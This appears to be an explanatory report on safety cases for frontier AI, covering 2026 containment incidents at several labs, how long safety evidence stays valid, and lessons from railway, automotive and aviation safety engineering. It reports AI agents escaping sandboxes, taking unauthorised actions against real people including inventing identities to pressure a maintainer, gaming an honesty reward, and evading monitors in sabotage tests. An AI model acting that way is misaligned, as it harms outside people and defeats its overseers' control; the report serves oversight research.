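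Anthropic had treated the partner's test environment as sealed, but it was not. In a safety case, that isolation would be an assumption about the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own security, but that work did not cover evaluations, especially third-party ones.

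Anthropic also didn't know which of its tests had been connected to the internet. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had access, but later found a set of transcripts from connected tests that this search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity. Mowshowitz points out that the August report relies partly on Anthropic noticing when its models misbehave, although it noticed these incidents only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

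The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released versions, which is normal for tests of hacking ability. Anthropic tried the classifiers from Claude Fable 5, a public model, on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three. An argument that the public model's safeguards work could therefore be correct and still not apply to these tests. The usual pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within the permitted scope.

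Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments still probably supported "very low" but wanted to reflect its uncertainty.

AISI's test differed from the others because its staff had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute had also switched off the filters against misuse. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. In the worst case, an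 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

AISI had left the network open and relied on the agents to keep to the exercise, so no barrier failed when they went outside it in about 8% of runs. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, notes that neither of the models responsible was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. A safety case for the commercial versions would therefore not have covered the test.

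Release-based safety cases depend on tests run before release. Kahn (2026) explains in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute* that many frontier companies let AISI test their models before release and often publish its findings with the model. Testers need the safeguards off to measure what a model can do. Collecting evidence for the released configuration therefore means running a more dangerous one, which needs its own safety argument.

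### Safety cases before training continues

In another incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, an agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agent off the internet. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the task. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

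OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during that pause, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The word "continuing" suggests that developers would repeat the check as the model changes, rather than get a single approval at the start.

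The proposal does not require full safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, so it seems to exclude the earlier stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It still goes further than OpenAI's frontier governance framework, which applies to models the company has deployed externally and to internal ones only "in some cases".

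A safety case for training would probably have to be a control argument. An inability argument is difficult because training is meant to make the model more capable, and a trustworthiness argument because the safety training isn't finished. OpenAI says that developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The case would therefore rest on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the model. Its claim might be that the run will not affect anything outside the training environment before the next review.

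Such an argument needs measurements of how the safeguards perform. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In the September incident, most of the delay came after a person had started looking into it, so a faster switch would have saved little time unless someone had also decided to use it sooner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a rule from August under which staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule applied to the September alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours, and a safety case that cited only the rule would have overstated the protection.

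### Reviews before staff get a model

Before OpenAI's staff can use a new model outside the isolated environments, the company tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of staff's work with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to see how the new model would behave. The company also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and it monitors everything its frontier models produce in internal use.

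Anthropic's August report also describes a review before internal deployment. The review's evidence comes mostly from earlier versions of the model, because the final version has had little use by then. One claim in the wider argument about misalignment has the same limitation, because it rests on experience with previous Anthropic models.

Evidence about an earlier version of a model is useful if little has changed since, but behaviour can change quickly in training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw that Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training to return to a version without these habits. A review based on a version from the week before could have missed them.

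Giving the model to a few closely monitored staff first would provide some evidence about the version that staff will use. Mowshowitz, who is critical of much of the August report, considers such a pilot valuable. The pilot would still expose the company to an unreviewed model, so the company needs to limit what the model can reach. It also has to enforce the safeguards that the review assumes. After the July incidents, Anthropic began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that employees could do so before.

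### Delay and missing evidence

Many researchers would object that full safety cases at this stage would slow their work for little benefit. Training runs change constantly, whereas the outside review of Google DeepMind's case took months. Safeguards also require computing power and staff. OpenAI's extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A company that waits may also fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common rules for all developers partly for this reason.

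The other half of the objection is that there is no finished model to test before training ends, so anyone writing a full case would have to guess at the model's abilities and behaviour. Long also doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply established safety engineering to advanced AI. A document full of guesses could give managers unwarranted confidence.

The incidents weaken the argument about delay, because developers who skip safety cases don't necessarily save time. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The September pause added to this delay. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Nobody can show that safety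 cases would have prevented these stoppages, and a company that spends time on them might still have to stop.

The lack of evidence matters more in some incidents than in others. For Anthropic's contractors and its outside tests, the missing evidence had little to do with the model. Someone needed to check whether the classifiers were running on the feedback platforms and whether the test environment had an internet connection. A developer can make both checks on the first day of training, and they take little effort compared with a pause of several weeks.

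In OpenAI's July incident, according to Anthropic's account, models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed environment. A safety case written in June would probably have cited that environment as evidence of safety and been wrong. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack the barriers before other models can. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Testing the barriers this way gives better evidence than describing them, but a model in training may become more capable than the models that did the testing.

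A safety case for AISI's test would have depended on the claim that agents with open internet access and no filters would keep to the exercise. There was no good evidence for that claim. The sensible response would have been to cut off the internet or have a monitor ready to end the run, rather than to do without a safety argument.

Anthropic's February report is the best evidence for the sceptics. It was a long, structured argument about the company's own risks, and it still overlooked the feedback platforms. Another document written in the same way might have overlooked them too. To avoid this, the author would need to list the access routes from network and account records, because staff working from memory may forget some.

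A short safety case that covers only containment, access and monitoring therefore seems justified before training continues, with fuller arguments about capability and alignment to follow once there is a model to test. Outside testers could follow similar rules. Anthropic now asks testers of its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and have a monitor that can end a run. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet connection may be false.

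A short case of this kind would not cover every threat from training. A model could stay inside its environment and still learn to cheat, or do poor safety research without anyone noticing. The harm might appear only once staff had begun to rely on the model.

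## Later model versions and how long a safety case stays valid

Anthropic's reviews before internal deployment rest mostly on tests of earlier versions of a model. Any safety case that stays in use long enough will also rest on tests of an earlier version, because its evidence describes particular software on a particular date. The validity window of a safety case is the period and range of changes for which its author claims it holds. If the window is too narrow, the company has to keep rewriting the case, and if it is too wide, people rely on tests of a model they no longer use.

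### What each kind of change does to the evidence

Changing the model invalidates more of a safety case than any other change, because capability scores, refusal rates and audits of the model's goals all describe the old weights. Evidence about login systems or the staff who check code can still hold, and so can some of the evidence about filters, although a filter may catch fewer of the new model's harmful answers. How different a model has to be to count as new is a matter of judgement. In its pilot report on sabotage by its own models, Anthropic (2025) counted nearly every fine-tuned version as new, because a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot. It exempted only patches that used less than 5% of the fine-tuning compute of a model it had already evaluated and that it didn't expect to change the model's alignment.

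A better scaffold undermines a safety case's claims about what a model can't do, even if the developer leaves the weights alone. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, might let the same model do hour-long software tasks reliably. The review doesn't conclude that this would make the model a serious sabotage risk, because the scaffold would be impractical and sabotage would take far more ability than those tasks do.

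Measurements of how well a safeguard works become less reliable once the safeguard changes. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a monitor for its coding tool, the model caught 50% of the simulated attacks, with false alarms on about 0.1% of ordinary internal traffic. But the monitor in daily use usually ran on whichever model was doing the coding, so upgrading that model also replaced the monitor. Anthropic checked that this arrangement caught malicious actions about as well as a weaker monitor did. Without that check, the Sonnet 3.7 results wouldn't have applied to the monitor Anthropic's staff were using.

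The world can also change while the model and its software stay the same. The old test results are then still accurate, but the assumptions about the environment may be false. Anthropic's pilot report, for example, assumed that no major government relied heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions and that no other major AI developer used it at scale. New research could also cast doubt on audits Anthropic had already finished, if it showed that a model with dangerous goals could get past all of the company's audit methods. For open-weight models, the world also changes as people keep making altered copies. Such changes are the easiest to miss, because a developer knows when it has released a model or replaced a filter but may never hear that a ministry has started to depend on its product.

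### The applicability clause in Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for safety arguments that company policy would require for more capable models. The analysis took six months, drew on hundreds of people and filled 60 pages, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Most of the evidence concerned Opus 4, but Anthropic wanted the conclusion to apply to similar models too, so it added a section on the report's "scope of applicability".

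The section lists 13 claims that the argument depends on. Beside each one is an example of something that would put it in doubt unless Anthropic investigated further. The examples include:

- a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least as much as frontier models improved in three months of early 2025
- a new model trained with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the last model covered
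- a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests
- a setting with an opportunity for sabotage where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing
- a critical safety or security team in which the model does nearly all the important work and no expert routinely reviews it in depth

Anthropic then applied the list to its newer models. Opus 4.1 passed after a shorter audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the report doesn't cover them, although both were already public when Anthropic finished it on 26 October 2025. The report disclosed this gap. METR agreed that sabotage risk was low for any model within the stated scope, and that Opus 4.1 was within it. It also asked Anthropic to show more clearly which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. Without that, a reader who learns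 that one of the 13 claims has failed can't tell how much of the argument still holds.

### Three rules and one awkward model

A safety case could use a simpler rule than Anthropic's list. It could stay valid until a set date, for any model no more capable than the one tested, or until a model crosses a warning threshold.

Suppose a developer tests five skills, and a score of 75 or more on any of them would be dangerous. The old model scores 60 on each. The new one scores 80 at finding software flaws and 55 on the other four, so its average is still 60. A good rule should stop the old model's safety case from covering the new one.

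If a safety case lasts three months and a new model comes out in the second week, a rule based only on the date would let the case cover the new model for another eleven weeks. The case for the fictional robotics company avoids this by also ending at the next model version. An expiry date is still useful because, unlike the other rules, it ends a case even if something has changed without anybody noticing.

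Anthropic used the rule about capability in its *Risk Report* of February 2026, arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research and development. METR found the report's evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including METR's own tests, which shows that a safety case can get stronger over time as well as weaker.

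The wording suits an inability argument, because if Opus 4.6 can't automate research, a model that is worse at research can't either. It wouldn't suit a claim about a model's goals, because a weaker model can have worse goals.

Even for an inability argument, "less capable" is ambiguous. The imaginary model is no more capable than the old one by average score, so the rule would wrongly cover it. Real models can also be hard to rank, even on sabotage alone. Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 on SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can do a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the models had a hidden place to write down their reasoning, Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of attempts and Sonnet 3.7 in 16%. When the monitor could read their extended reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Opus 4 in none, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task.

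The obvious repair is to compare the models skill by skill and require that

C*ₖ*(new) ≤ C*ₖ*(old), for every skill *k*

This correctly excludes the imaginary model, but it would also exclude almost every other model. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one at 20 skills, and each score is independently as likely to go up as down by chance. The probability that no score goes up is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The author therefore has to allow small increases and decide how large an increase is safe.

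A warning threshold is a score set below the dangerous level. The old safety case holds until a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. This works for the imaginary model if finding software flaws has its own threshold and somebody tests the model against it before release. A threshold on the average score would miss the problem, as would a set of thresholds that left out this skill. The rule also depends on a model just below the threshold being unable to reach the dangerous level before the next test.

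Thresholds can be hard to apply in practice. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the one Anthropic uses for AI-accelerated research. It is met when a model's capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

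METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerated research. On 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, citing its rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

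Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, as ai.rud.is notes. Models already score close to the maximum, so further improvement hardly shows, and a threshold set on these tests gives no warning of it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that automated research capabilities are becoming harder to measure in general.

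Anthropic has avoided one such judgement by lowering the threshold for a new report. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it committed to writing a new report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective assessments. Deciding whether a model has improved is easier than deciding whether it is dangerous, though this approach means writing more reports. The imaginary model would still not require a new report if Anthropic judged improvement by an average.

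The pilot report's longer list did exclude a model rather like the imaginary one, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic excluded Sonnet 4.5 because of its additional capabilities and its increased evaluation awareness, a tendency to notice when it is being tested. For Haiku 4.5, it cited only evaluation awareness. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, so this trait weakened the evidence from the alignment audit. A rule based on general capability would not have excluded Haiku 4.5.

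### A six-month margin when progress doubles

Every rule that leaves a margin for improvement depends on how fast models improve. The best available estimate for one company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing records, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

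Suppose a developer shows that its model is six months of progress away from a dangerous level, at the pace of that earlier period. If progress then runs at *r* times the earlier pace, the margin lasts 6/*r* months:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | How long the margin lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 6 months |
| 1.1 (METR's lowest estimate) | 5.5 months |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models included) | 4.3 months |
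| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 3 months |
| 2.9 (METR's highest estimate) | 2.1 months |

A developer that retests every four months would be well in time if the pace hadn't changed, but a month late if it had doubled. The range in the table comes from analysing the benchmarks in different ways. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so a retest would be due after about 2 to 4.6 months.

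The margin shrinks further if the pace keeps rising, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop that rise over the next year. If the pace rose steadily from 2 to 3 over three months, the six-month margin would last about two and a half months.

The estimate applies to well-defined tasks at Anthropic. A safety case about biological weapons depends on how fast models improve at biology, and that pace could be faster or slower than the estimate. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. It would still be imprudent to plan on the old pace, because retesting too often wastes some work, while retesting too late may leave people using a dangerous model under a safety case that no longer holds.

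Anthropic's pilot report partly solves this problem by stating one of its limits as an amount of progress, equal to three months' worth at the early-2025 pace. If progress were twice as fast, a model would reach that limit in about six weeks, whereas a fixed expiry date would stay the same unless someone rewrote it. But someone has to measure the progress, and saturated tests make that difficult.

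### Old evidence in new reports

Part of a safety case's validity window has usually passed before anyone outside the company can read the case. Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026, but the report covered only the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. Its evidence was already 30 days old, and at double the earlier pace, 30 days brings as much progress as 60 days did before. The covered period also ended before the release of Claude Opus 5.

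Outside reviews came later still. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. If the developer in the example had a three-month margin at the doubled pace, that margin would have run out before either review appeared.

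SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts the interval between these reports at three to six months. If the interval is six months and the publication delay is the same, a reader could be relying on seven-month-old evidence by the time the next report comes out. The system cards Anthropic publishes with new models may provide newer test results, but test results are not themselves an argument that the overall risk is acceptable.

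Delaying publication makes the evidence older, but some of the delay is useful because review and revision can improve the argument. Anthropic sent METR its draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and published the final version 69 days later. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After several rounds of revision on both sides, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained.

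A developer can set its margin to allow for the delay. If it retests every four months and needs another month to analyse the results and act on them, the margin has to cover five months. At double the earlier pace, those five months bring as much progress as ten months did before, so the six months in the example are too few.

### Dynamic safety cases

If a full case takes six months to write and its margin lasts three, the developer can't start from scratch each time. A dynamic safety case is meant to solve this by linking claims to measurements that software monitors, so that when a measurement changes, the developer can see which part of the argument needs work. Aviation safety researchers had already proposed linking operational monitoring to changes in a safety argument. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Carlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) adapted methods from self-driving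 cars and tried them on a safety case about hacking.

One claim in the cyber template is that a model can't complete a certain hacking exercise. The developer could attach an indicator to this claim, such as the success rate of the newest model version with the best public scaffold, and set a limit of 5% (an invented figure). If a new scaffold raises the rate to 12%, the software marks the claim as doubtful, along with the claims that depend on it, up to the top-level claim. The separate branch about new kinds of attack is unaffected, so the team can concentrate on the branch that failed. People still have to decide whether to repair the argument, add a safeguard or withdraw the model.

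No frontier AI company appears to have published a safety case that works this way. Anthropic's list of 13 claims is the closest, but staff have to review it by hand. Some of its limits would make good indicators, because a computer could count reinforcement learning episodes or the staff with access to a model's records. Others depend on somebody noticing outside news, such as a credible report about how a government uses AI.

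How Anthropic applied the list to Opus 4.1 shows what continuous monitoring could add. For six of the 13 claims, Anthropic's only explanation is that nothing changes with the release of Opus 4.1. That is reasonable for the release itself, but two of the six concern how governments and other AI developers use Claude, which can change without a new release. Those two claims need separate, regular checks.

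Indicators can only cover what their designers thought to measure. For example, if Anthropic had tracked the share of public traffic passing through its biological classifiers, the indicator would have shown no problem during the months when the classifiers were off for contractors.

Someone also has to act when an indicator crosses its limit, and in OpenAI's September incident that took hours.

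## How safety engineering handles interfaces between systems

A single company rarely builds a whole railway, car or chemical plant. The maker of a signalling computer may never see the line it will run on, and the railway can't examine every detail of the computer's design. Established industries have therefore developed ways for one company to rely on another's safety work. Usually the supplier makes a limited safety claim about its component and attaches application conditions, which are the conditions of use under which the claim holds. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, must then show that it meets those conditions.

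### Conditions in three industrial standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires a supplier that claims a component complies with it to provide a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide from an industry group, explains that both sides need the manual because the manufacturer knows how the component can fail but not where it will be used, while the integrator knows the rest of the system, the surroundings and the maintenance arrangements but not the component's design.

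A level sensor that sticks at "full" does no harm in a tank that could overflow, because the fault closes the inlet, but the same fault is dangerous in a boiler that must not run dry. The supplier can describe the fault, but only the integrator, who knows how the sensor will be used, can tell whether it is dangerous.

For hardware, the manual must state how the component's outputs can fail, how often to expect each failure, and the maintenance and operating environment those rates depend on. For software, it must describe the interfaces, the safe state the program falls back to, and the assumptions its developers made. It must also identify the configurations the claim covers and any functions that should not be used for safety purposes.

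The supplier needs evidence for all this, and IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment. The 61508 Association recommends assessing the component separately from the finished system, because the component's assessor has to see confidential design information. The integrator must still check the manual against how it will use the component. A certificate can't replace that check, because anybody can issue one and its figures may describe only the best configuration.

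ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, has a procedure for a "safety element out of context", which is a component that a supplier develops before knowing which car it will go into. According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry association, the supplier has to guess what a future car will need and record these guesses as "assumed safety requirements", along with "assumptions of use" about the car and the integrator. The supplier's safety case covers only the assumed requirements, and only if the assumptions are true.

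The integrator then compares both lists with the actual car. If either list doesn't match the car, the integrator has to add safety measures or choose another component. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip manufacturer's safety manual, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption.

A component designed for many cars will have functions that a particular car doesn't need. ZVEI advises the integrator to make sure these functions can't run, for example by monitoring which functions the program calls. A general-purpose AI model has the same problem on a much larger scale, because any one customer needs only a small part of what it can do.

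The railway signalling standard, EN 50129, has the most explicit rules about conditions, which NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch edition, calls "safety-related application conditions". Each one must be linked to at least one hazard and must name who has to meet it, such as the operator or the maintenance team. If nobody can identify a hazard that would follow from breaking a condition, either it isn't a real application condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. The recipient must also be able to understand and audit the condition using only documents available to them.

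An integrator that relies on other companies' safety cases has to account for every condition in them. It can provide evidence that it has met a condition, or pass the condition on to the next user by including it in its own safety case. An independent assessor reviews the work, and the railway decides whether to accept the system. Requiring companies to account for every condition would be useful in AI, because it prevents one company from overlooking a condition in another's safety case.

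The rules also apply after installation. The EU Agency for Railways' *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022) requires a risk assessment and a check of safe integration whenever anyone adds or modifies an element, however small the change. According to BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of EN 50129, published in May 2026, keeps a clause on dependencies between safety cases, and Britain will withdraw the 2018 edition in May 2029.

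### Modular safety cases

Aircraft designers faced a different problem when they began putting many functions on shared computers that engineers could reconfigure during an aircraft's life. Kelly (2001) pointed out in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* that a conventional safety case describes one fixed, complete system. Every reconfiguration could therefore require a new safety case.

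Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, proposed building a safety case from modules that correspond to parts of the system. Each module lists the claims it guarantees, the claims it needs from other modules, and the context it assumes. A contract records which guarantee meets which need. When engineers replace a part, they can keep the rest of the safety case if they find that the new part's module offers the same guarantees under the same assumptions.

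Someone has to put the modules together and check that their assumptions are compatible and that their claims don't rely on each other in a circle, because pairing up statements in the contract isn't enough to establish this. Suppose a model supplier claims that a product is safe if the customer filters dangerous answers, while the customer claims that it is safe if the supplier filters them. Both claims can be true even if nobody filters anything.

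Modules also have to be independent in practice. Bate and Kelly (2003) argue that a modular safety argument requires a system whose designers planned for this independence, including by preventing one part from interfering with another. If one program can overwrite another's memory, a change to the first can invalidate the second's guarantee without breaking any term of the contract. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly therefore treats the structure of the safety case as something to design, like that of the software.

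### A contract with one condition unmet

Take an imaginary supplier that sells an AI agent for maintaining online shops. The supplier guarantees that unauthorised actions by the agent will not cause serious damage. Its argument is that a monitor will detect such actions, a person will stop the agent, and backups will repair whatever has happened by then. An integrator runs the agent day and night for a shop. The contract follows the railway format, with a hazard for each condition:

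| Condition for the integrator | Hazard if it isn't met | Integrator's evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only the model version and scaffold that the supplier tested | An untested agent behaves differently | Version records; automatic updates switched off | Yes |
| Give the agent no way to change the backups | The agent destroys data that nobody can restore | A test in which the agent's account could not alter them | Yes |
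| Have someone who can stop the agent read every alert within 10 minutes | An unauthorised action continues | Staff rota covering 9 am to 6 pm, Monday to Friday | No |

If the conditions are A₁, A₂ and A₃ and the guarantee is G, the supplier has shown that

(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → G

The integrator can conclude that the guarantee G holds only when all three conditions are met. The rota covers 45 of the 168 hours in a week, so G applies about 27% of the time. An alert that arrives just after 6 pm on Friday could go unread for almost 63 hours.

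To close the gap, the integrator could hire night staff or switch the agent off when nobody is watching. It could also ask the supplier to repeat the tests with a delay of 63 hours, but the agent might well fail them. Or it could ask the shop's owner to read the alerts at night. Under the railway rules, the integrator would then have to write that condition into its own safety case and name the owner as the recipient.

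The integrator must do more than write "alerts monitored", because NEN specifically warns about conditions that people wrongly believe they have applied.

### The condition missing from Ariane 5

A contract can't enforce an unwritten condition. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. That July, the official inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4.

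The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's position and movement. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit had failed a fraction of a second earlier because it was running the same software. The main computer processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

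Engineers had protected four of seven similar conversions against this kind of error. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload, and because they thought those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true for Ariane 4, but the specification for the reused unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody was required to check whether the reasoning still held.

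An application condition such as "the horizontal velocity value must stay below 32,768" would have given the integrators a limit to check the new trajectory against. The faulty calculation also had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but kept running because of a requirement from Ariane 4. ZVEI's advice is meant to catch unneeded functions like this.

### How STPA finds hazards when no part has failed

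Ariane 5's inertial units had a design error, but neither had worn out or broken. Many older safety methods are designed mainly to find broken parts. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), for example, engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which focuses on interactions between components and on feedback between the system and its surroundings.

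Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA on the principle that safety is a control problem. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which hazardous states could lead to them. They then map the controllers, which can be people, software, companies or regulators. Downward arrows show the commands each controller gives, and upward arrows show the feedback it receives. A regulator's rules and a manager's staffing decisions also count as commands, so the map can cross company boundaries.

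For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to stop the shop's AI agent, these would be:

- nobody gives the command when the agent is doing damage
- somebody gives it at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving customer records
- it comes too late or in the wrong order
- it doesn't last, because another program restarts the agent

Finally, the analysts look for why a controller might act this way. A common reason is that the controller has a mistaken picture of what it is controlling. For example, the integrator might think that the supplier watches for alerts at night, while the supplier thinks that the integrator does. Nobody would then press the stop button, even if the agent, monitor and button all worked perfectly.

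The mid-air collision of a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows how serious such a problem can be. It killed all 71 people on both aircraft on 1 July 2002. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

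An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late that a Tupolev and a Boeing were on a collision course, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, but its crew followed the controller. The Boeing's crew were also descending, following an instruction from their own TCAS, and the two aircraft collided.

TCAS worked as designed on both aircraft. On the ground, one person was working two control positions, and maintenance had taken the phone lines and part of the warning system out of use. But the BFU also found a systemic cause. Aviation authorities had not properly integrated TCAS into the rest of air traffic control. International, national and airline rules about it were incomplete and partly contradictory.

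On an STPA map, two controllers give commands to the same aircraft. The one on the ground gets no feedback about what the other has ordered, and no consistent rule sets which has priority. Analysts could find this hazard without assuming that anything fails.

A contract check that compared the two systems' safety arguments could also have found this problem. TCAS keeps aircraft apart if crews follow TCAS, and air traffic control keeps them apart if crews follow the controller. A crew can't follow both when their instructions conflict.

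STPA produces scenarios and safety requirements but doesn't estimate the probability of an accident. Analysts can also miss a controller or a link when they map the system.

### Dividing an AI macrosystem

Clymer and colleagues adapted this older engineering tradition to AI in their 2024 scheme, which they modelled on methods such as FMEA. The developer takes six steps to assess the macrosystem, meaning everything it wants to deploy, people included:

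1. Define the macrosystem and the deployment decision.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify assumptions about the deployment setting.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems.
5. Assess what each subsystem could do alone.
6. Assess what the subsystems could do together.

The assumptions in step 3 are close to application conditions. One example is that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Under the railway rules, each company would have to supply evidence that it does, which would be hard to collect from thousands of customers.

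For step 5, the obvious calculation would give each of *n* subsystems the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, so that the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues reject this, partly because a developer that catches one attempt will react. In their simplest example, it switches off all its AI systems until a new safety case has been approved. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. Once there has been an attempt, and if attempts are independent, the chance of this is

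P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

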